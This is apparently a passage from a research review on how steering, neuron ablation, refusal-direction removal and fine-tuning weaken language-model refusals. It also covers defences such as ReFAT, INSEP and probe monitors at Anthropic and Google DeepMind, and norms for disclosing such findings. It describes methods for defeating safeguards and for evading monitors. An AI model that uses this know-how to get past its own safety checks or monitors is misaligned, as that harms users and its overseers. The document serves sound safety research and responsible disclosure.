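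How much safety a model loses also depends on how a developer steers it. *SteeringSafety* evaluated several methods on three small models and found severe losses for some combinations of method, model and type of safety, but not for others. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) points out that even a vector meant to improve safety may produce more unsafe behaviour if someone reverses its sign.

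### When only the provider steers

An attacker may benefit from steering that someone else applies. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a provider that steers its own model to make it more useful, and an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies. The researchers tested two kinds of steering on three models from 2023 and 2024.

The first made models more willing to answer, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma 7B and from 2% to zero on Llama 3 8B. The second made models more likely to write valid JSON, a format that other software can read. It raised the share of valid outputs from 61% to 74% on Llama 2 7B and by smaller amounts on Llama 3 8B.

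Both made the models easier to jailbreak. With steering, automated attacks such as PAIR and TAP succeeded more than 80% of the time, and in some cases nearly 99%. These attacks also work on some requests without steering, so steering accounts for only part of those success rates.

The result for willingness is not very surprising, because Xiong and colleagues made that vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. This is close to a deliberate attack on refusal, even though all the example requests were harmless. The JSON result is more worrying for developers, because a request for a particular format has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, making the usual openings of a refusal less likely. The model then tends to continue as it began, a tendency GCG also relies on.

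Automated attacks can make many attempts, so even a small loss of caution in a model can greatly increase their chance of success. If steering raised the chance of success per prompt from 2% to 6%, an attacker with 25 independent tries would succeed 79% of the time instead of 40%. A provider that tests its steered model by sending each harmful request once would see only the increase from 2% to 6%.

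### Steering guided by a probe

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tried a method that adapts the change to each request, rather than relying on the same vector to work for all of them. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 techniques and trained probes to predict, from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. They then changed the activations of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters until the probe predicted success.

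A linear probe always gives an attacker the same direction in which to change a model's activations, but a small neural network can give different directions depending on the starting activations. Suppose a probe predicts success when the product of two activation values is high. At (1, 2), raising both values increases the product. At (−1, −2), raising them decreases it, so the attacker has to lower both. The gradient of the probe's output gives the right direction in each case.

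| Intervention | Average compliance with 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% |
| Steering with a linear probe | 27.8% |
| Steering with a small neural network | 41.0% |
| The strongest ordinary jailbreak prompt | 49.4% |
| Steering with the same kind of network, in reverse | 4.8% |

Kirch and colleagues limited the steering strength to keep the models' MMLU scores roughly the same, so an attacker who cared less about quality might get more compliance. Within that limit, steering did worse on average than the best jailbreak prompt, even though steering requires access to the activations. The study is better evidence about how jailbreaks work than about a new threat.

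The probes were at least 70% accurate on jailbreak techniques included in their training data, but often no better than chance on others. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is compatible with the evidence for a refusal direction, because several kinds of prompt could weaken the same refusal signal in different ways. It also suggests that a defence based on known jailbreaks may fail against new ones.

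### Safety neurons

Directions usually spread across many of a model's components, but some researchers have tried to locate refusal in individual neurons, the units in a model's layers that each compute one number. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) looked for these "safety neurons" in diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several rounds rather than writing one token after another.

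They recorded which neurons were active on different kinds of prompt and trained a simple classifier to pick out those most closely linked to refusal. They then set those neurons' outputs to zero. The attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 73.8% on the model LLaDA and from 1.9% to 86.6% on Dream, while both models mostly kept their general abilities. These increases are far larger than the effect of a typical random direction, so the chosen neurons are related to refusal.

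Dumitrescu and colleagues cite an estimate that safety neurons make up about 1% of a model's parameters, which would be about 70 million parameters in a model with 7 billion. Describing them as "a few neurons" is therefore misleading, and the evidence does not show that refusal depends on a single tiny component.

Safety neurons can also be in the same place in related models. Dream and another diffusion model, Fast-dLLM, both started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. When the researchers found the safety neurons in Qwen2.5 and switched off their counterparts in the other two, the attack success rate rose to 73.2% on Dream and from 7.0% to 86.3% on Fast-dLLM. A direction normally has meaning only in the model it came from, but models that share an ancestor seem to be a partial exception. Someone who studies a popular open-weight model could therefore learn how to edit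 models that others have built from it.

The same idea could apply to a mixture-of-experts model. If safety training concentrated refusal in a few experts, someone who controlled the router could send tokens to other experts instead. This would work only if those other experts could still answer competently and did not also refuse.

### What this means for services that offer steering

A company that steers its chatbot toward a consistent tone could unintentionally weaken its refusals. Korznikov and colleagues tested this risk on a commercial service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. They turned up the "brand identity" feature on Llama 3.1 8B with the service's default settings. When the model was asked for a scam email, its response began with a refusal but went on to include the email.

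McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing the service. It also filtered what users sent and what the model returned, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. Removing harmful features could not have stopped this attack, because the "brand identity" feature has a harmless label. The filters could have stopped it, but apparently they let the scam email through.

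Goodfire has since withdrawn the service. In a February 2026 notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, the company said only that it had deprecated its demo and programming interface, and didn't mention safety.

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, still lets people steer models, up to 240 times an hour. At that rate, trying 1,000 features on one harmful request would take a little over four hours, so the limit would slow an attacker but not stop them. Neuronpedia's terms of use forbid illegal activity, though its operators write there that they are not sure how anyone could use the site for it. This relaxed approach is reasonable for small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B, because an attacker could download the model and steer it without any limit.

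People also share steering vectors online, and a user who downloads one cannot tell from its name what else it does. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker could share a vector that jailbreaks other people's models, although the community that shares these vectors is still small. The paper proposes rejecting vectors that are too similar to a known harmful direction and removing any part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction. Together, these checks stopped the attack in every combination the researchers tested, but a check based on the refusal direction would probably miss features like those in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

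Testing each steered model before release is a more general safeguard, but it takes many requests to be reliable. A vector that makes a model answer 5% of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse has a 36% chance of passing a test with 20 such requests. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) also showed that someone can weaken refusal on one narrow subject, which broad refusal benchmarks may miss. A separate filter on the answers does not depend on the steered model's own refusals, but the scam email shows that filters can fail too.

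The risk would be greater if a company offered steering on a closed model, because customers could then change the activations of a model whose weights they cannot download. An attack that averages random directions needs only that access. A service could make the attack harder by letting customers choose only from features it has tested, instead of accepting any vector they send.

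## The same measurements used for defence: hardened training and probe monitors

A developer can also remove the refusal direction while training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model must then learn to recognise those requests by other signs. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method called ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*.

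### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues first checked whether different jailbreaks have a common effect. They attacked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. Successful prompts moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the refusal signal to its usual level, most of the attacks stopped working. He and colleagues' measurements of individual heads suggest that this is not the whole mechanism, but it gave Yu and colleagues a cheap way to imitate an attack during training. ReFAT works as follows:

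1. Every four training steps, it computes a new refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction shifts as the weights change.
2. On some of the harmful requests, it removes the direction from the activations at every layer.
3. It adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely despite the removal.
4. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations alone and trains the model to answer helpfully.

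Suppose a model refuses when its evidence of harm adds up to more than 4, and a request produces 5 along the refusal direction and 1 elsewhere. Ordinary training does little to strengthen the weaker evidence, because the total of 6 is already enough for the model to refuse. If the direction is removed during training, the total drops to 1 and the model complies, so training strengthens the other evidence until it exceeds 4 by itself.

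The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Model | Ablating the refusal direction | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point. When Llama 3 was trained on the same examples without removing the direction, ablation still succeeded 50.8% of the time, so the removal accounts for nearly all of the improvement against that attack. ReFAT needed 1.5 model runs per training step, compared with 2,566 for an older method that searches for new GCG prompts during training.

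Some GCG suffixes still worked on the hardened Llama 3. They made it answer in Italian or slang, which differed greatly from the instructions Yu and colleagues had used to compute the direction. The researchers recommended using more varied instructions.

### A less favourable retest

Two years later, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight open-weight models and attacked them with four versions of abliteration and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. ReFAT scored worse than no defence on five of the eight. On Qwen2.5 7B, ReFAT raised the average harm score from 0.50 to 0.70.

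Their overall score also penalises defences that damage the model:

score = (1 − average harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of the MMLU score kept

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. On Qwen2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, had an average harm of 0.075, a lowest quality score of 0.936 and no loss on MMLU. Its overall score was therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. Without the quality terms, a broken model could score highest. One defence reduced harm to 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but the defended model gave a direct answer to only 17% of questions.

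The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and they used ReFAT's default settings on models nobody had tuned it for. ReFAT did help on a version of Mistral 7B, the closest match to one of the original models. But a developer cannot assume that the 2024 results will carry over to a new model.

### Making refusal harder to cut out

Abliteration may work so well because chat models refuse so uniformly. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals, in which the model gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then explains the ethical reason. The training data paired 4,289 harmful requests with these refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

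| Model | Refusals before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100% | 20.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, longer refusals | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100% | 96.7% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Attacking the retrained models did more damage. Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points, and about 11% of its responses became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities. A simpler explanation may be that the usual attack measures activations just before the answer starts, when a model that opens with a neutral overview may not yet show much sign of refusing. If so, an attacker who adapted to the new format might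 do better than these figures suggest.

Other defences try to mislead the attacker's measurement. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a decoy signal on harmful requests, so that the attacker removes it and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which studies a related form of deception, reports that an attacker who adapts to the decoy still succeeds 65% of the time.

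*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the refusal signal with random stand-ins and edits later parts of the model to respond to these as they would to the original signal. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score after abliteration from 5.7 to 7.8, with little loss of ability. On Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from −16.0 to −1.3, but the attack still partly worked, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%.

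INSEP blurs the difference that the attacker measures. It calculates how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along the refusal direction, relative to their spread:

separability = (difference between the means)² / (sum of the variances)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the means to 3.5 and 2.5 and raises both variances to 2, the separability falls to 1 / 4 = 0.25, and the difference in means is then of little use for identifying refusal. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers, so it has to base refusals on some other pattern.

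INSEP had the best average score on all eight models, 0.80 overall compared with 0.47 for no defence. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the harm score under ordinary abliteration from 0.80 to 0.05. The comparison favours INSEP somewhat, because only INSEP was trained specifically against prefilling, and the attacker's prompts largely overlapped with its training data. Brugere and colleagues also did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

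### Which defences survive fine-tuning?

An attacker who can't remove the refusal direction can still fine-tune the model. Brugere and colleagues did not test whether INSEP survives fine-tuning.

Some defences target fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests abliteration against both. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. In these figures, a request counts as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it, which favours the attacker. TAR's advantage over SEAM is also uncertain, because on another set of requests the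 paper gives the attack success rate against TAR as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav added simulated abliteration to the training, which reduced success rates by 10% to 20%. *Fool's Gold* puts the remaining success rate at 49% to 68% against several versions of the attack. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning that adapts to the defence and preserves the model's abilities defeats tamper-resistant training in general. So none of the defences that protect refusal has been shown to withstand a determined attacker who can retrain the model.

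Kuo, Smith and Yadav attribute the problem to the harmful knowledge that these defences leave in the model from its first round of training, which an attacker only has to extract. A developer could instead filter the most dangerous documents out of the training text before that first round. Removing refusals would then unlock much less, because the model would have learned few details about how to make a weapon. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is much harder than training the model to stop refusing.

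That makes filtering the more promising defence against fine-tuning, but the developer must decide what to remove before an expensive training run, and some of the removed text may be useful to doctors and biologists. A capable model might also work out the missing steps, or use documents that the attacker puts in the prompt. Filtering should work best for rare, specialised knowledge. It suits hacking less well, because GLM-5.3 learned to find vulnerabilities partly through practice, and defenders need the same skill.

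### How a probe monitors a model

A company that runs its own model can check each conversation with a separate classifier instead of relying on the model to refuse. The classifier is usually another language model, which has to process all of the first model's input and output. A probe avoids most of this work by using activations that the first model has already computed.

If the activations at one token are (3, 3, 1), a simple probe might multiply them by the weights (1, 0.5, −2), add the results and subtract 1. The total is 1.5, which a standard formula converts into an 82% probability of harm. The company sets a threshold above which the system blocks the answer or sends the exchange to a more thorough check.

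Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it can easily react to a single misleading word. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore average its scores over 16 tokens during training. Their training labels describe whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange with a harmless opening would train the probe to flag harmless openings. To prevent this, they give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful.

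### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's system guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier made from a smaller Claude model. The final decision combines both scores. The table compares this system with others the company tested while developing it. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

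| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

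The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two serious jailbreaks, so finding only one does not show that the final system is safer. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the official test found such jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

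In December 2025, Anthropic measured how often the final system flagged real traffic, without letting it block anything. Out of a million requests, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the second stage, which would flag about 500. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less. This makes sense, since a classifier scores the text while a probe measures how the model has processed it. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

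### What Google DeepMind reported

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which often resemble ordinary security work. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful ones. The team's preferred probe instead uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens.

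The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job at over 10,000 times the cost.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long, harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
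| Attacks missed in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in conversations of several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed after another model had rewritten them | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Flash was clearly better than the other. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% to Flash, the overall error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

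Even a low false alarm rate causes problems when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks, and a 0.7% false alarm rate on the rest produces about 7,000 false alarms. A second check can filter out these false alarms, but a probe that blocked requests by itself would mostly block harmless ones.

Those people would often be security researchers, moderators and others who work with dangerous material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmful and harmless requests about the same topics. A probe on a Llama model, with a threshold taken from ordinary test data, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Probes seem to be much better at recognising a sensitive subject than at judging what the user wants to do with it.

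### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that many of the internal signs of harm that probes rely on remain after a successful jailbreak. They took harmful requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused, and paired each with a jailbroken version that worked.

In Llama 3, the jailbreaks suppressed 21 attention heads, mostly in the earliest layers, and made 17 others, mostly in the middle layers, more active. Artificially suppressing eight of the 21 raised harmful compliance from zero to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by disabling a small part of the refusal mechanism while other parts still respond to the harm. The sample was small because most jailbreaks failed, leaving 176 successful pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

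Yin and colleagues then built a detector that reads the remaining signals and needs no training. They scored it with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On Llama 3 8B it averaged 0.888 over ten test sets, slightly above WildGuard (0.880), a model made to detect harmful text. Llama 3's own refusals scored 0.797. On Llama 2 7B, however, the detector reached only 0.752.

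How well a probe works also depends on which tokens it reads. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that use only the prompt's final token. They caught at least 96% of the plainly harmful requests in two standard sets, but missed many requests from another set once the researchers had wrapped them in known jailbreak templates. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of these but also raised more false alarms. The signal may still have been present at earlier tokens, which is a reason to read all of them. Google's probe reads every token of the prompt, and Anthropic's reads every token of both the prompt and the answer.

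A small study, *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025), used internal measurements to interrupt jailbreaks instead of detecting them. The researchers identified connections in Llama 2 7B that helped produce agreement and switched them off for the first token of the answer. The model then refused 80% of one set of jailbreaks, compared with 30% when the researchers started the answer with a random token instead. But the edited model often repeated itself, and they did not check how it handled ordinary requests.

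### Keeping a monitor useful

Monitors that read activations can fail when an adversary optimises against them. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Developers can make such optimisation harder by keeping the monitor's weights, scores and thresholds private, so that outsiders learn only whether the service answered. But secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to check the monitor, a problem that affects publication too. Combining several kinds of monitor helps if they make different mistakes, as Anthropic's probe and classifier did.

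Each time a company updates a model, it also has to check whether the old probe still works and retrain it if necessary. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one particular version of a model represents information.

Good results on stored examples are not enough to justify deployment. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a monitor adding only one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute needed to run the model. But they advised against taking the result at face value until people had tried to break the monitor, adapting their attacks to its responses. Testing can also continue after release. Anthropic invites security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5 so it can review them.

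### Who benefits

Probes mainly benefit whoever runs the model. A company that hosts a model can read its activations, add a second check, suspend an account and replace a monitor that fails. It can do the same with an open-weight model if customers use its servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the monitor.

Developers who release weights therefore have to build their defences into the model before the first release. Truong warns that his method doesn't work if applied later, because anyone with the original weights can edit those instead. The defence must also withstand attacks invented after the release, because the developer cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. If a new attack breaks a hosted model's monitor, the company can retrain the monitor for every user at once.

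## When and how to disclose findings that can be misused

A company can only retrain a monitor against an attack it knows about. Publishing the attack informs the company but also anyone who might use it, so researchers who find an attack have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

### What the researchers decided

Zou and colleagues shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing the paper and code for GCG, the search method for jailbreak suffixes. Their ethics section argues that the attack was easy to implement, that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They also expected the release to add little harm at first, because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks.

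The researchers tried to withhold the attack suffixes and quoted only fragments in the main text, but they printed whole conversations with the suffixes included in an appendix. They expected these examples to stop working once the companies had seen them, which would limit the harm, but printing them added little to the argument.

It is harder to judge whether any dedicated team would have found the attack. The same paper describes earlier attempts at automatic search as unreliable and notes that some researchers had reported failing at it. But GCG is only a small change to AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that could already jailbreak some models, so a competent team was probably only months away from finding it.

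Later results mostly support the decision to publish GCG. Zou and colleagues warned that the underlying weakness might remain. Huang and colleagues later found that GCG rarely worked on Llama-3 by itself, but often did once it also suppressed the refusal direction. GCG also became a standard test for new defences, including ReFAT. Attackers without a model's weights had simpler options, such as PAIR, so GCG was probably never the main danger to chatbots.

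Arditi and colleagues were in a different position, because the models they studied were already on other people's computers. They released their code too. They had argued in a forum post that publication introduced no new risk, but in the paper they acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models. They still did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They hoped that evidence of how fragile refusals are would inform policy before models became more dangerous.

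The claim about the risk of releasing weights has held up fairly well. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, writing the start of the model's reasoning worked almost as often as editing the weights, so attackers had a good alternative. The prediction that the number of people removing refusals would rise only "marginally" looks too low, given the automated tools and the commercial service that followed. But withholding the paper would have been too late to prevent this, because a hobbyist had released an edited model before the paper appeared.

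The ethics section also considers only open-weight models, so it misses the risk to closed ones, which Huang and colleagues later attacked using the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues came close to anticipating this when they showed that a successful suffix suppresses the refusal direction, but they said it was unclear whether jailbreak prompts transfer from open models to closed ones.

Defenders also used the finding quickly. Yu and colleagues built ReFAT on it in the same year, and later teams designed defences specifically against abliteration.

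### Does interpretability favour defenders?

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn (2022) argued that interpretability research helps safety more than it helps the people who create risks. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it creates a threat and may never produce the vaccine. Better ventilation, or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, protects people without creating a new threat.

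Hobbhahn thought most interpretability research was more useful for safety than for building stronger models. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the model's developers can act at once, for example by switching it off. Using the same knowledge to build a stronger model takes further work. The tools also don't require more capable models, and they can be used during training, before deployment. Lessons from one type of network often apply to others. Developers might one day automate the tools and apply them quickly to each new model, though he was unsure about that. Most generally, he argued that safety research can hardly do without interpretability, while people who only want better performance can get it by trial and error.

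Hobbhahn mostly used "risk" to mean faster progress towards powerful AI, not jailbreaks, and his argument is less reassuring when applied to jailbreaks. He warned that understanding one specific phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, and refusal is one such phenomenon. Computing a jailbreak suffix to study it also resembles the virus research, because the attack exists immediately and the defence may never work. Unlike a virus, though, a suffix does not spread by itself, and a company can block it.

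In a comment on the post, Peter S. Park objected that a published tool would probably end up in the training data of future AI systems. A system with goals its developers did not intend might then know how the tool works and what the developers expect it to show. Park agreed that safety research needs interpretability, but doubted that the other advantages would still hold by the time such systems exist. He suggested keeping new tools off the internet, in an encrypted or offline library that researchers share.

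Such a library would also keep tools from human attackers, but fewer people could then check the tools. Outside checks have mattered in this field. For example, another team retested ReFAT and discovered that it can do worse than no defence.

### Publishing by default or keeping secrets by default

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered the case for secrecy in more detail. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to work out the computations inside a model. They began with the benefits of publishing. Other researchers can build on the work and find its mistakes, newcomers can join the field, and people explain their results more carefully when they know strangers will read them.

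Their main worry was again that understanding models better would help people build more powerful ones. They knew of two papers on improving AI systems whose authors confirmed that an interpretability result was a core motivation. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* likewise knew of no lasting advance that came from interpretability, but called this weak evidence, because few advances of any kind last and a single exception could matter a lot.

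Hobbhahn and Chan recommended choosing an audience to match the risk. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted colleagues, post on a specialist forum, upload a preprint or submit to a conference, and each step reaches more people who don't share the researcher's concerns. Researchers can't take a paper back once people have downloaded it. Hobbhahn and Chan rated detection methods, such as probes, and further examples of something already known as lower risk. They also warned that a few publications will account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so five harmless papers do not show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

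The researchers who were consulted disagreed about confidentiality. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought the choice of research topic mattered more, because work that would do direct harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper also thought researchers should often avoid such work. Another contributor wanted the field to agree on confidentiality rules before anyone had a result that needed them. Nanda later supervised the paper on the refusal direction, so he presumably expected its publication to do little direct harm. Researchers can therefore accept his rule and still disagree about which papers it excludes.

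The AI safety company Conjecture adopted a much stricter rule in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Each project is secret, private or public. A project is secret by default if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI, and each secret project has a written list of everyone who may know about it. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

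The policy rests on a calculation about leaks. If each person who knows a secret keeps it with probability *p*, all *n* of them keep it with probability *p*^*n*. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if *p* is 0.99 and 21% if *p* is 0.95. The paper on the refusal direction had seven authors. If *p* were 0.95, they would have had a 70% chance of keeping the finding secret, not counting anyone who helped them or commented on a draft.

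Conjecture admits that secrecy seriously hinders research, because most ideas solve nothing by themselves and are valuable only when they get other people thinking, and because researchers do better work when they can ask many people for advice.

The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so even this policy would have allowed Arditi and colleagues to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan's advice has the same gap, because a researcher who asked only whether a finding would accelerate AI progress could conclude that a new jailbreak was safe to release.

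### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) deals directly with misuse. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI.

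Under one framework, publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can use it. It helps defenders only if the knowledge is new to them, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach the people who need it.

Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Disclosing a flaw in locks helps them much less. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Publishing research on uranium enrichment helps defenders even less, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

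Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in software. They set aside other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, which might still justify publication. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For example, people recognise a colleague by voice, and criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone.

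Refusal removal is hard to fix because people who removed the refusals on purpose will not install a fix. Suffix attacks on a hosted model are closer to ordinary software flaws because one company controls the system. The framework therefore leads to different conclusions about disclosure for two attacks that exploit much the same mechanism.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that a paper adds little to earlier work, or that someone else would soon publish the same result. Suppose each of ten papers cuts the cost of an attack by 10%. Every author can truthfully call their contribution small, but together the papers cut the cost by about 65%, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

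Both teams relied partly on this kind of reasoning. Zou and colleagues pointed to similar techniques in the literature, and Arditi and colleagues called the effect marginal. The claim that any dedicated team would have found GCG is more relevant, but only if it is true of teams that want to misuse chatbots, because if only academics could have found it, they could have chosen not to publish it.

The rule requires each researcher to act as though everyone else will follow it, which is unrealistic in a large and competitive field. A researcher who withholds a finding may lose the credit for it without protecting anyone. Agreed rules at laboratories or journals would work better than individual restraint.

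### How software researchers report flaws

Computer security does have such rules. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation, has handled such reports since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. A typical case goes as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator if the company does not respond.
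2. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
3. The company prepares a remedy, ideally a patch.
4. The finder, the company or the coordinator publishes the flaw, and users install the patch.

According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, publication is usually planned for 45 days after the first attempt to contact the company, unless the reporter negotiates another date. A deadline stops a slow company from keeping the problem hidden. The delay matters because, as CERT/CC warns, telling people about a flaw without telling them what to do about it can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives.

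Private reporting suits hosted AI models in some ways. The owner is easy to identify and can update the model or its filters for every customer at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to install a patch. The owner can also block a particular suffix and train its filters on similar ones, but Zou and colleagues did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. A private report gives the company time to block one version of the attack, but attackers can look for another.

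A flaw in language models also rarely affects only one company's models. Zou and colleagues informed four developers, but their suffixes also worked on other open models, including Falcon and ChatGLM. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* describes guidelines for such cases, written by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Telling more developers is fairer, but it also makes a leak more likely, by the same reasoning as in Conjecture's policy.

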